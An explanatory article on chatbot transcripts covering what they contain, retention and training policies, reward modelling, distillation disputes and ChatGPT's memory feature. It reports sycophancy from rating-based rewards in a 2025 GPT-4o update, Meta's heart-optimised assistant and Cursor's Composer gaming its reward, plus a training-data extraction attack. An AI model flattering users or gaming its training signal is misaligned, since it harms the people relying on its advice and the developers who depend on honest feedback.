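# Chat transcripts as commercial and strategic assets: training data, ad targeting and the national-security concern over foreign chatbot data

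## What a chat transcript contains and who holds it

An AI chatbot answers messages in ordinary language using a large language model, a statistical system trained on very large amounts of text. ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, is the best known; Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and the Chinese service DeepSeek work in much the same way. The model usually runs on company servers, and the provider (the company that offers the chatbot) normally keeps a record of each conversation. This record, called the chat transcript, consists of the user's messages, the replies, uploaded files and the data logged with them. Companies use transcripts to train models, build profiles of users and choose advertisements. Governments worry about who else might read them, especially when the provider answers to a rival state.

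### The parts of a transcript

A hypothetical user, a nurse at a naval base, opens the free version of a chatbot on her phone one evening. She asks whether she can afford a $9,000 loan, giving her monthly pay and what she owes on two credit cards, and attaches a photograph of the lender's offer. Then she asks about a knee pain that began when she took up running again between night shifts. Finally, she asks which running shoes to buy.

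The provider now has her questions, the replies, the photograph and much more. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 people in the United States and Europe who obtained their ChatGPT records through their right of access under EU data law and donated them. Each message came with an identifying number, a time and the name of the model that answered. Separate files listed the replies the user had rated and the conversations the user had shared. If the chatbot searched the web for shoes, the record may also include the search queries it wrote, the addresses of the results and the pages it cited, which *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) documents in exports from some platforms.

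Most chatbots also generate a title for each conversation, here perhaps "Loan, knee pain and running shoes". *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2027) treats the conversation title as a second record of the content, since anyone who obtains it learns the subject without seeing the messages.

OpenAI also collects data about the user and the device. Under the May version of its *US privacy policy* (2026), this includes the user's name, date of birth and payment details, the network address, the device's type and identifiers, the time zone and a rough location, plus a precise location if the user allows it. The network address alone might place the nurse on the base. If she connects her phone's contacts, OpenAI uploads her address book, including details of colleagues who have never used a chatbot. Advertisers may tell OpenAI what she has bought. A version in force since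 September 2026 also covers the advertising history and interests of people on the Free and Go plans, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI privacy policy*, a third-party summary.

The last part is what software infers from all this. The nurse never wrote that she was short of money, but a program can infer it and add it to her file. OpenAI states that it does not process sensitive data to infer users' characteristics, though it does estimate their age. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) tested what others could infer from the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 donors in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed every message that their filter flagged as stating the writer's age, gender, religion or the like, then asked a freely downloadable model to guess the donors' characteristics. On a scale where 1 is perfect, its guesses scored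 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Its errors were also systematic. It mistook half of the women for men, often because they wrote about technical subjects, and identified nobody aged 45 or over.

### How much people write, and how much of it is personal

The nurse told the chatbot about her debts, her symptoms and her reasons for asking, in her own sentences and in one place. A search engine typically receives only a few keywords. A "like" on a social network carries even less information, because it is a single click on something another person wrote.

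*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used automated methods to classify a representative sample of conversations, which numbered 1.5 million according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. By July 2025 about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. They sent over 2.5 billion messages a day, or roughly 29,000 a second, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. In September 2026 OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users, but the number of people is probably lower. The 2025 study counted users by accounts and browser cookies, so someone with two accounts could appear twice, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026).

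Most of this traffic is unrelated to work. Chatterji and colleagues found that the non-work share of messages had risen from 53% to more than 70%, and that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. The mix differs by provider. Computer and mathematical tasks accounted for 35% of Claude.ai conversations sampled in February 2026, according to Anthropic data cited in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so Anthropic presumably holds proportionally more code. Pictures are also a growing part of the traffic. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that making, analysing and finding media account for 7.8% of ChatGPT messages.

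Messages about practical matters can contain personal information. The nurse's loan question would count as practical guidance in the 2025 study, but it includes her salary. The study placed only 1.9% of messages under relationships and personal reflection, which Silicon Canals read as evidence against the idea that people treat chatbots as confidants, but that figure doesn't measure how much personal information the messages contain.

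Researchers who count disclosures instead of topics get much larger numbers. Karnam and colleagues found personal data in 35% of their donors' conversations and in 22% of all turns (a turn is one message and its reply). The most common kinds were location, family and friends, and health. Zaman and Garimella flagged 34.5% of 1.24 million messages as containing disclosures. Of the flagged messages, a quarter concerned jobs and education, 19% habits and lifestyle, 12% mood and personality, 11% location and 6% salary or wealth. Just under 2% of the flagged messages, some 8,000, contained account credentials. People rarely stated their gender or sexual orientation outright, and mostly revealed personal information while asking for help with something else.

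Such figures depend heavily on the method, as the estimates for health show. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found personal health data in 21.31% of 179,057 conversations from donors in the same four countries, and rated 3.62% a high or extreme privacy risk. In the message-level count, physical and mental health together make up less than 2% of messages. Part of the gap arises because a long conversation counts as soon as one message mentions a symptom. The teams' different definitions of health data probably explain the rest.

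All of these studies used language models to do the labelling. Karnam and colleagues' model matched human judgements on personal data 79% of the time. Their donors were paid volunteers with at least 100 conversations each, so "about a third" describes regular users, not everyone who has tried a chatbot. But the people with the most to hide may well have declined to take part, which would lower the figure.

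Use also seems to become more personal with time. In the same donated records, health's share of topics was a third larger with GPT-4o than with the earlier GPT-3.5, while programming's share fell by half. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), conversations about health and self-care tied with tutoring as the longest, averaging just over three turns, compared with 1.35 for translation.

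Chat and search histories look about equally good for sorting users into broad demographic groups. Zaman and Garimella had both for 212 Indian donors and used the same model to guess the donors' traits from each. ChatGPT logs gave better guesses of age (0.54 against 0.44 for Google searches), education (0.78 against 0.73) and voting preference (0.52 against 0.46). Google searches did better on income (0.62 against 0.56) and religion (0.75 against 0.71). With so few people, gaps of a few hundredths mean little. The case that transcripts are special therefore has to rest on details such as the sum owed, the date the pain began or the reason for asking.

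### The path of a message

When the nurse presses "send", her phone encrypts the message and sends it to the provider over the base's network or a mobile carrier's. The network operator can see which service she is using and the size of each packet of data, but it cannot read the words. An observer can sometimes guess the topic of a reply from packet sizes alone, and *From Models to Services* (2026) reviews this weakness among others. On the web version, third-party scripts built into the page may also collect some of the text.

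The provider's servers decrypt the message, and from this point the company can read it. The servers then assemble a prompt, the text that goes to the model. A language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the prompt usually repeats the conversation so far. When the nurse asks about shoes, the prompt also includes what she said earlier about her loan and her knee, and whoever runs the model receives all three.

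The company that runs a chatbot's model may not be the one that offers the chatbot. The largest providers run their own models, though often on rented machines. OpenAI, for example, lists hosting and cloud services among the vendors that may process or store personal data on its instructions. Smaller providers commonly buy the model's answers from an inference provider, a firm that runs models on its own servers for others. They may also go through a router, a service that forwards each request to an inference provider, so choosing a model by name does not determine which company will process the prompt. *Forty Questions* (2026) tested 104 access points for 14 open models on the router OpenRouter, where prices for the same model differed up to thirtyfold.

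A router can work without keeping the text of a chat. For billing, it needs the time, caller, model, length and cost. Even these details can reveal something about the chat, and *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (2026) is about this problem.

After sending the reply to the phone, the provider saves the exchange in the user's history, and parts of it may enter security logs and backups. Some inference services also keep processed versions of recent prompts in a short-term store, called a cache, to avoid repeating the same computation.

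The company's rules, more than any technical barrier, determine who can open the saved copy. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor any content to prevent misuse, gives vendors such as support and safety services the access they need for their tasks, and may disclose data to authorities when it believes the law requires this. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users and found that they would pay $11.20 a month to keep humans out of their conversations, more than for any other privacy feature on offer, including keeping models out.

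OpenAI commits to removing a deleted conversation within 30 days. It makes exceptions for legal duties, security and fraud, and for text from users who allowed training, if it has already de-identified the text and separated it from their accounts. Even if the nurse deleted her conversation the same night, a copy might still exist a month later, or for as long as a court required.

She could keep her prompts on her own computer by running an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The prompts may still be saved on its disk. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) reports a test in which some unique strings put into prompts for such local software could later be recovered from its files, until a logging setting was switched off.

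### Consumer accounts, business accounts and programming access

The rules for a chat depend on how the user accesses the chatbot. A person with a consumer account, free or paid, has a contract with the provider on terms the provider writes. OpenAI may train its models on what consumers type unless they opt out, and it personalises advertisements for those on the Free and Go plans.

With a business account, the customer is an organisation, and its agreement with the provider governs the content instead of the public privacy policy. This shifts some control over the data from the individual to the organisation, because the administrators of a ChatGPT business account may read what its members write. If the nurse had used an account from her hospital, her employer could have found out about the loan.

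The third way to reach a model is through an application programming interface, or API, which lets a program send prompts directly to the model. A customer agreement applies here too, but the customer is a software developer, and the person typing may never learn which company's model the app uses. If the nurse asks about her knee in a small health app, the app's maker is her provider and keeps its own transcript under its own policy, regardless of what the company behind the API has promised.

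API and business customers can sometimes obtain zero data retention, a promise that the company will not routinely store prompts and replies after answering a request. Without this promise, some providers may log or inspect prompts even when they do not train on them, according to a reporting checklist for researchers in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026). The checklist also states that scientists may use MIMIC, a family of medical datasets, with OpenAI's models only if zero retention is switched on.

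Even under this promise, the server must hold the text while the model works on it. The word "routinely" allows for exceptions, and records of time and length may remain. The promise also binds only the company that makes it, so a router that stores no prompts may still forward them to an inference provider that does. Outsiders have no direct way to check that a company has stored nothing. ChatGPT's Temporary Chat, which consumers sometimes mistake for the same thing, is weaker. OpenAI keeps those conversations out of the user's history and does not train on them, but it may hold them for up to 30 days.

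### Why stored text is an unusual asset

A provider that trains a model on the nurse's conversation still has the conversation and can use it again to choose an advertisement, settle a dispute or answer a subpoena. Anyone who obtains a copy can use it too. According to Zaman and Garimella, such logs already reach researchers, the public through released datasets, courts that order their retention, and advertising businesses. People could foresee few of these uses when they wrote the text. Some of the messages that Karnam and colleagues collected date from December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's launch and long before it carried advertisements. Transcripts have also become easier to analyse. Sorting a million messages by what they disclose would once have taken a large staff, but two researchers at Rutgers University did it with a model that anyone can download. Neither the user nor the company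 can therefore put a firm price on a transcript on the day it is written, and a different company may be the one that learns its value. OpenAI's policy, for example, allows personal data to pass to a successor along with its other assets if OpenAI merges or goes bankrupt.

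## How conversations become training data

Before a company can use stored transcripts to improve a chatbot, it has to decide whose conversations it may use, remove identifying details, discard most of the remaining text and look for signs of whether each reply was good. Most published work uses the resulting data in post-training, the stage in which developers adjust a model that has already learned to predict text so that it gives replies people find useful. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists material from users, human trainers and researchers as one of three sources for its models, along with public web pages and data from partner organisations.

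### Whose conversations are eligible

The nurse in the earlier example has a free personal account, so her questions about the loan and the knee are eligible for training unless she opts out. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, an opt-out covers only new conversations. Business, education and healthcare workspaces and the API are exempt by default. People who have opted out can still unintentionally release a conversation by rating a reply, because OpenAI may then train on the whole exchange. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, saved chats stay in the account until the user deletes them or a workspace rule removes them, so a regular user's account can hold years of material.

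Anthropic used to train on consumer chats only if users switched the setting on. In August 2025 it moved to an opt-out model (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented this as a new choice for people on the Free, Pro and Max plans. Existing users had until 8 October to pick a setting, and after that they had to pick one to keep using Claude. The change applies to new chats and coding sessions, and to old ones that the user reopens. It does not apply to business, government, education or API customers.

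The same choice determines how long Anthropic keeps the text. It stores chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. It also keeps feedback on replies for five years. If a user deletes a conversation, Anthropic will not use it in future training. Wheeler adds that the company may still process some content from people who have opted out.

The other large chatbots had broadly similar defaults in 2025. Google saved Gemini chats for 18 months unless the user chose another period, and it kept chats that human reviewers had read for up to three years, even after the user deleted them. Even with the activity setting off, it held new chats for up to 72 hours. Microsoft stored consumer Copilot chats for 18 months and offered an opt-out from training. xAI let Grok users opt out and deleted chats from its private mode within 30 days. DeepSeek's policy allowed training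 on users' text and set no fixed storage period. Meta gave American users no general way to opt out of training on their Meta AI chats.

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman et al., 2025), a Stanford study, compared the policies of six American developers. All six appear to train on users' chats by default, though this is uncertain because the policies often omit essential information about what the companies do. Some companies keep chats indefinitely. The material may include uploaded files and sensitive information such as health and biometric data. The policies describe what the companies allow themselves to do, but not how many eligible conversations are used for training.

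### Cleaning and sampling

Companies say little about how they remove personal details. OpenAI "takes steps" to reduce them before training, and Anthropic uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. Meta has published the fullest description of such a pipeline. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) explains how the company improved the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger.

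Meta's software screens the logged conversations for safety problems and high-risk identifiers before any annotator sees them. It then converts each remaining prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses these lists to drop prompts that are very similar to one another. Finally, at least 10% of the sample must come from the first turn of a conversation, because first impressions matter to the product. No single character may supply more than 3%, because a few very popular characters could otherwise dominate the training set.

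This kind of screening works best on details with a recognisable form, such as names, phone numbers and account numbers. The nurse's transcript could lose all of those and still describe someone who works night shifts at a naval base, owes money on two credit cards and has a bad knee, and a colleague might well recognise her. People read some of this text. OpenAI, for example, lets a limited number of authorised staff and contractors look at users' content to improve its models, unless the user has opted out, and sends selected portions to outside firms for annotation.

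### Finding out whether a reply was any good

Chat transcripts rarely show whether the chatbot's answer helped the user. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 82% of the messages gave no explicit verdict on the previous reply, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

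*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied the same collection and found more feedback. It classed about 36% of follow-ups as second attempts that contained some feedback. That count included users who merely refined their request, which probably explains most of the gap between the two counts. Praise was rare in both, at under 2%.

A correction is more informative than a rating because it shows what was wrong. Suppose the chatbot tells the nurse to stretch every morning before work, and she answers that she works nights. In Jin and colleagues' first method, the model uses her complaint to rewrite the earlier reply. The rewrite and the original then form a pair in which the rewrite is preferred. Such pairs are called preference data. A user who asks for a second version of a reply and chooses between the two can supply a pair directly.

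The second method doesn't require the user to complain about a reply. A program summarises the user's past conversations, the model writes 64 candidate replies to a request, and a scoring model picks the best and worst for that user. These two replies form a training pair, so even a single question with no follow-up can yield training data.

Many of the signals are clicks or other user actions. Users of Meta's assistant can attach a heart to a reply, and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that they do so for roughly 0.1% of messages. Hearts are concentrated in emotional chats, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to close a conversation, so a model that learns from hearts learns mostly from those situations. Another signal is whether a user continues the conversation within ten minutes, which Nie and colleagues tried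 to predict.

Programming tools get much denser feedback. Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, offers suggestions that the programmer either accepts by pressing the Tab key or ignores, within moments. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the feature handled over 400 million requests a day in September 2025. For Composer, Cursor's model for longer coding tasks, the company can check whether an edit remains in the user's code.

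All of these signals can be wrong. Users often object when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request, and a scoring model trained on these objections learns to give refusals lower scores. Peng and colleagues found only 572 such cases in a set of about 186,000, but correcting them raised their smaller model's accuracy on requests that deserved a refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. Accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful answer should score higher, fell from 97% to 72%, so it is debatable whether the corrections improved the model overall.

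Politeness causes a different error. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, retrained very small models every night on the attempts that simulated users seemed to approve of. When the program that read the reactions counted polite thanks as success, three of five runs collapsed after the first night. In customer-service tasks, where the customer could not see whether the job had been done, 80% of the attempts used for retraining were failures that the customer had thanked the agent for. Real users and larger models may behave differently. Still, the nurse is in much the same position when she thanks a chatbot for medical advice she cannot check.

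### From preferences to a trained model

Developers commonly use preference data to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives any reply a numerical score. The Bradley–Terry formula, published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons, connects the scores to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of replies A and B, and σ turns any number into a probability. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 69% of the time.

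The loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) is −ln 0.69, or about 0.37, if the person chose A, and −ln 0.31, or about 1.17, if the person chose B. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters after each batch of comparisons, and an unexpected choice produces a larger adjustment.

Only the difference between the scores matters. Replies scoring 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 69%, so scores from different conversations are not comparable. Meta ran into this problem when it looked for difficult prompts by picking those with the lowest average scores. Long conversations scored low regardless of difficulty, and the selection contained four times too many romantic and role-play prompts. The team switched to prompts whose candidate replies varied most in score.

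The comparisons are noisy, even when paid annotators make them. In one experiment by Nie and colleagues, reward models matched a single annotator's choice about 60% of the time and the unanimous choice of three annotators about 71% of the time.

Ordinary users usually see one reply and react to it, so there is no second reply to compare it with. Peng and colleagues sorted these reactions into four levels, from explicit rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4), and trained their model to estimate the probabilities that the reaction to a reply would be above level 1, above level 2 and above level 3. The reply's score is 1 plus the sum of these probabilities, so probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a score of 2.6.

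Once a reward model exists, the chatbot writes several replies to each prompt and the reward model scores them. The developer can then train the chatbot to imitate the highest-scoring reply, a method called rejection sampling. Alternatively, the developer can use reinforcement learning, which changes the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring replies more likely.

Cursor bases its training reward directly on whether programmers accept or reject its suggestions. In Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's simplified example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. Training on this reward therefore favours showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%.

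### What the companies gained

Meta tested each new version of its character model for seven days on randomly chosen users, while a control group kept the old one. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch in July 2024 increased engagement. The best results were an 8.8% rise in how regularly people used the characters and a 19.4% rise in how much active users used them. Paid annotators supplied the main training signal, and new features such as image generation also helped, so these gains do not measure the value of transcripts alone.

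One of Meta's experiments comes closer to isolating the value of transcripts. The team trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. Training on the recent prompts led to 10.6% more use per active user and 1.6% more regular use.

Cursor's new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both are relative changes over the same number of opportunities, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%, so the benefit was mostly fewer interruptions. Composer's gains were also small. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that 2.28% more of its edits stayed in the code and that users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. But Cursor can release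 an improved version as often as every five hours, so small gains may add up quickly.

The academic results are larger, but they start from weaker models. Jin and colleagues trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on WildChat conversations, and ten people preferred their replies to the original model's in 73% to 74% of cases. In an automated comparison, learning from users' corrections improved the win rate by 23.4 points when the team first removed poor examples, but by only 2.5 points when it did not. In an experiment with simulated users, the method also raised average scores on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%.

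Peng and colleagues' reward model scored 69.7% on the hardest part of a test that pairs correct answers with wrong ones written in a more attractive style. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, an older general test, Peng and colleagues' model scored 86%, while the top model scored 95.1%.

A company can also use conversations to choose between models without training the chatbot on them. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li and Nath, 2026) describes a classifier at Meta that predicts engagement from sample replies. Li and Nath compared the classifier's predictions with live results for 489 pairs of versions from 27 experiments, and concluded that it could help decide which versions should get the limited testing time with real users.

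### When users' approval misleads

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, and began to withdraw it within days. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces part of the problem to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

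Ratings can favour agreeable replies. By OpenAI's account, the new ratings signal combined with other changes, including fresher data and better use of memory (stored facts about a user, described in a later section), to weaken the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not measure how much each change contributed.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. The user trial was poorly suited to catching the fault because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings used in training, and people who enjoy flattery tend to approve of it in a trial too.

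Meta found a milder version of the problem when it increased the reward for hearts. Han and colleagues compared three versions of its assistant, each on at least a million prompts. A small weight on predicted hearts raised the actual number by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The tone became more bubbly, and over-optimised versions began ending conversations with "Bye! Sending Love!" Scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Hearts correlate with users returning, but that doesn't show that a model that gets more hearts serves people better.

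The only version of Meta's character model that disappointed failed in a similar way. A reward model trained on user traffic rated version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In live use, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues have since aimed to keep such win rates below 65%. They no longer use predictions of thumbs-up and continued chatting as a direct reward, only to help select examples. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common, and seldom give one for a useful clarifying question.

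Programming gives clearer feedback, but Cursor still had trouble training Composer. Its pipeline at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer was not penalized for issuing one on a difficult task, and training made such commands more common. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues caught both problems and changed the reward. Sycophancy is harder to detect in the same data, because programmers notice when they don't get working code, while a flattered user may have no reason to complain.

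### What remains in the model after deletion

A model consists of numbers called parameters, and training changes many of them slightly with every batch of text. OpenAI states that its models do not store copies of their training data. A model contains no separate file of text, but it can still reproduce some passages word for word, which researchers call memorisation.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) showed that ChatGPT can reproduce text from its training data. They asked it to repeat a single word forever, and after a while it began to produce unrelated text. For about $200, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data, which they confirmed by finding the same text in large collections of web pages. They could not measure how often private chats resurface, because nobody outside the company has a copy of those chats to compare.

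Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated in their training data, and larger models are more likely to memorise text in general. OpenAI removes duplicate content partly for this reason. A model is therefore unlikely to reproduce the nurse's single conversation about her knee word for word, but a confidential memo that hundreds of employees paste into their personal accounts is at greater risk.

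Deleting the transcript does not undo the training. The transcript's effect is spread across a vast number of parameters and mixed with the effects of millions of other texts, so no parameter can be labelled as hers. Later training has also built on the result. The reliable remedy is to retrain without her chat, starting from a version of the model that predates its use, but this is far too expensive to do for each request. Researchers have developed cheaper "unlearning" methods, but it is difficult to prove that they remove the information rather than just make it harder to retrieve. The wording of the policies therefore matters. Anthropic's promise about deleted chats applies to future training, and OpenAI's opt-out applies to new conversations.

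### When a rival wants the replies

Companies can learn what people want from the user's half of a transcript, and competitors can use the chatbot's half to train a cheaper model to imitate its answers. This is called distillation, and companies often do it legitimately with their own models or with models whose licences allow it. Kongsilp used a 32-billion-parameter model to label users' reactions, then trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to match its labels on 47,800 of those reactions. The training took under an hour on one graphics processor. The small model labelled only 30% of new examples, but those labels matched the larger model's 92% of the time.

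A distiller can collect a chatbot's replies without stealing stored conversations, by opening accounts, asking its own questions and saving the answers. Public collections of chats also contain such replies. Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's half of the WildChat conversations with text from an open-weight Llama model to avoid training on OpenAI's output.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI complained to the US Congress about DeepSeek that month, and American officials later made similar accusations against Chinese developers. Beijing denied them. A provider's records can show that linked accounts were used to ask suspicious questions, but it is harder to prove from outside what happened to the answers.

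Sixteen million exchanges is a small number for this industry. ChatGPT received about that many messages every nine minutes in mid-2025. If distillation on this scale is worthwhile, then well-chosen questions put to a strong model can be more valuable than a much larger number of ordinary chats.

### Do more users make a better model?

The usual argument for a data advantage is that a popular chatbot collects more conversations, the conversations improve the model, and the better model attracts more users, who then add more conversations. If this is right, the market leader's archive of transcripts is an asset that newcomers cannot match.

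Some evidence suggests that data from a wide range of people is worth more than a long record of a few. Peng and colleagues trained reward models on datasets of equal size, one series with ten times as many users as the other, and the models trained on data from more users consistently did better. Jin and colleagues found the same when they compared 1,268 users with 10. These numbers are tiny for a chatbot company, so the studies leave open whether adding users still helps when a company already has close to a billion.

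Meta's results suggest that archived conversations lose value quickly. Nie and colleagues trained a reward model on preferences gathered up to September 2024 and tested it on live conversations annotated that December. It picked the preferred reply 51.3% of the time, barely better than chance, while a model trained on data up to December was right 66.9% of the time. An established company therefore benefits from having current users and retraining often, but its old transcripts protect it from competitors much less than their volume suggests.

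User data also seems to help models match users' preferences more than it improves their abilities. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, scoring replies with knowledge of each user's history improved personalisation by 8.3 points over a generic reward. On a standard test of following instructions, the two approaches scored 77.9% and 77.0%. Tuning for social chat even made Meta's character model worse at mathematics. Its seventh version scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68% for the Llama model it started from.

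Developers can generate mathematics and programming problems and check the answers automatically, without involving users. Cursor trains Composer mainly in simulated coding environments and supplements this with feedback from real programmers. OpenAI reports that it increasingly uses synthetic data, especially where real examples are scarce. Paid experts also remain important. Even Meta, with millions of users to learn from, relied mainly on trained annotators for its reward signal because it could control the quality of their work.

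Cursor's success fits both sides of the argument. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor's Composer 2.5 came close to the best coding systems of the time at a much lower cost. In one comparison it cost $0.44 per task, against $4.14 for a leading Claude model at its highest setting. Cursor could evidently compete with far fewer users than OpenAI, which counts against the idea that the largest audience wins. Yet few newcomers have as much feedback as Cursor gets from people doing exactly the work its model is for.

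The data advantage is therefore most plausibly narrow. Current conversations from the right users help a company tune a product to their preferences, but help less with skills that software or experts can test. To measure the difference, a leading developer would have to train the same large model with its users' chats and again without them, spending the savings from the second version on experts and synthetic problems. None of these companies has published such a comparison.

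## How memory turns conversations into a profile

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude offer a memory feature, which stores facts about a user and feeds them into later conversations. A user who has mentioned a bad knee, for example, doesn't have to bring it up again each time she asks about exercise. Memory keeps part of a conversation as readable text attached to the user's account, whereas training spreads the conversation across a model's parameters, where nobody can locate it.

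### From a chat to a list of facts

During a conversation or after it ends, a model picks out details that might be useful later and rewrites them as short notes, such as "User is vegetarian". The company stores these notes separately from the chat. When the user starts a new conversation, software adds notes to the prompt along with the user's question, without changing the model's parameters.

In the simplest version, the software joins the full set of notes, M, to the question, q. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) writes this as p = [M ‖ q]. Other systems add only the notes closest in meaning to the question, but *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of excessive personalisation, found that memory systems tend to return something even when no stored note is relevant.

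OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that when ChatGPT's memory launched in April 2024, it wrote notes only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as "remember". In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that reviews past chats and combines what it finds. OpenAI released a rebuilt version in June 2026, first to paying users in the United States. It had cut the computing power the system needed to about a fifth, which made it practical to offer it to free users too.

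The newer system maintains a broad summary instead of a list. Depending on the plan and region, it may also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. It revises notes as time passes. After the date of a planned trip, for example, the note describes the trip as already taken.

The nurse's conversation about her loan, her knee and her shoes might produce the following entries.

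| Possible entry | Basis in the conversation |
|---|---|
| User works night shifts. | She said so. |
| User owes money on two credit cards and is considering a $9,000 loan. | Summary of what she said |
| User has had knee pain since taking up running again. | Summary of what she said |
| User wants running shoes that suit a sore knee. | Inference: she asked about shoes after asking about her knee. |
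| User is short of money. | Inference from her debts and the loan |
| User is training for a race. | Unsupported guess |

All six entries would look equally factual in a later prompt. Automatic updating could add errors. If she turned down the loan without telling the chatbot, a system that rewrites plans as past events might record a debt she doesn't have.

### What ChatGPT saved about 65 people

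*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study for the ACM Web Conference, examined real ChatGPT memory entries in the records of 80 of the 300 donors recruited by Karnam and colleagues. ChatGPT saved these entries with an internal tool called "bio", which left a fixed phrase in the record whenever it updated the memory. The team searched for this phrase and found 2,050 entries from 1,058 conversations, belonging to 65 of the 80 people. InternetUA's *Невидиме стеження у чатах* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes the users as coming from the European Union, but 27 of the 80 lived in the United States.

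The team looked for words such as "remember", "store" and "add to memory" in the messages that triggered an entry. Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed such a request, so ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked. The paper lists English trigger words, but 30 of the 65 people wrote mainly in other languages, so the search may have missed some requests. It probably didn't miss many, because Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* found signs of an explicit request for only 0.6% of 12,112 memories from 766 users in a more international collection.

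Dash and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the memory entries using definitions from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. It labelled 575 entries (28%) as personal data and 151 (7%) as special-category data, which has stronger legal protection and includes information about health, religion and sexual orientation. Of the 65 people, 59 had personal data in their ChatGPT memories and 35 had special-category data. Health appeared in 61% of the special-category entries. OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not save such sensitive information unless the user asked.

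These labels are approximate, since GPT-4o's matched the researchers' only 74% of the time on average. The 28% figure is also low by the GDPR's standard, which defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person and so arguably covers every entry in a named user's account. The paper's text reports names in 41% of entries, which is impossible if only 28% contain personal data. A chart in the conference version suggests that names make up 41% of the personal details found.

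The team found psychological information in 52% of entries, using seven categories from research on "theory of mind", the ability to understand what other people think and feel. Desires were the most common, appearing in 73% of these entries, followed by intentions (16%), emotions (14%) and beliefs (11%). An entry could belong to several categories. Some entries were intimate, such as one recording a user's fear of failure in career decisions. But "desires" includes ordinary preferences, so a note that someone likes short answers would presumably count. InternetUA calls these entries deep psychological assessments, which is misleading for many of them.

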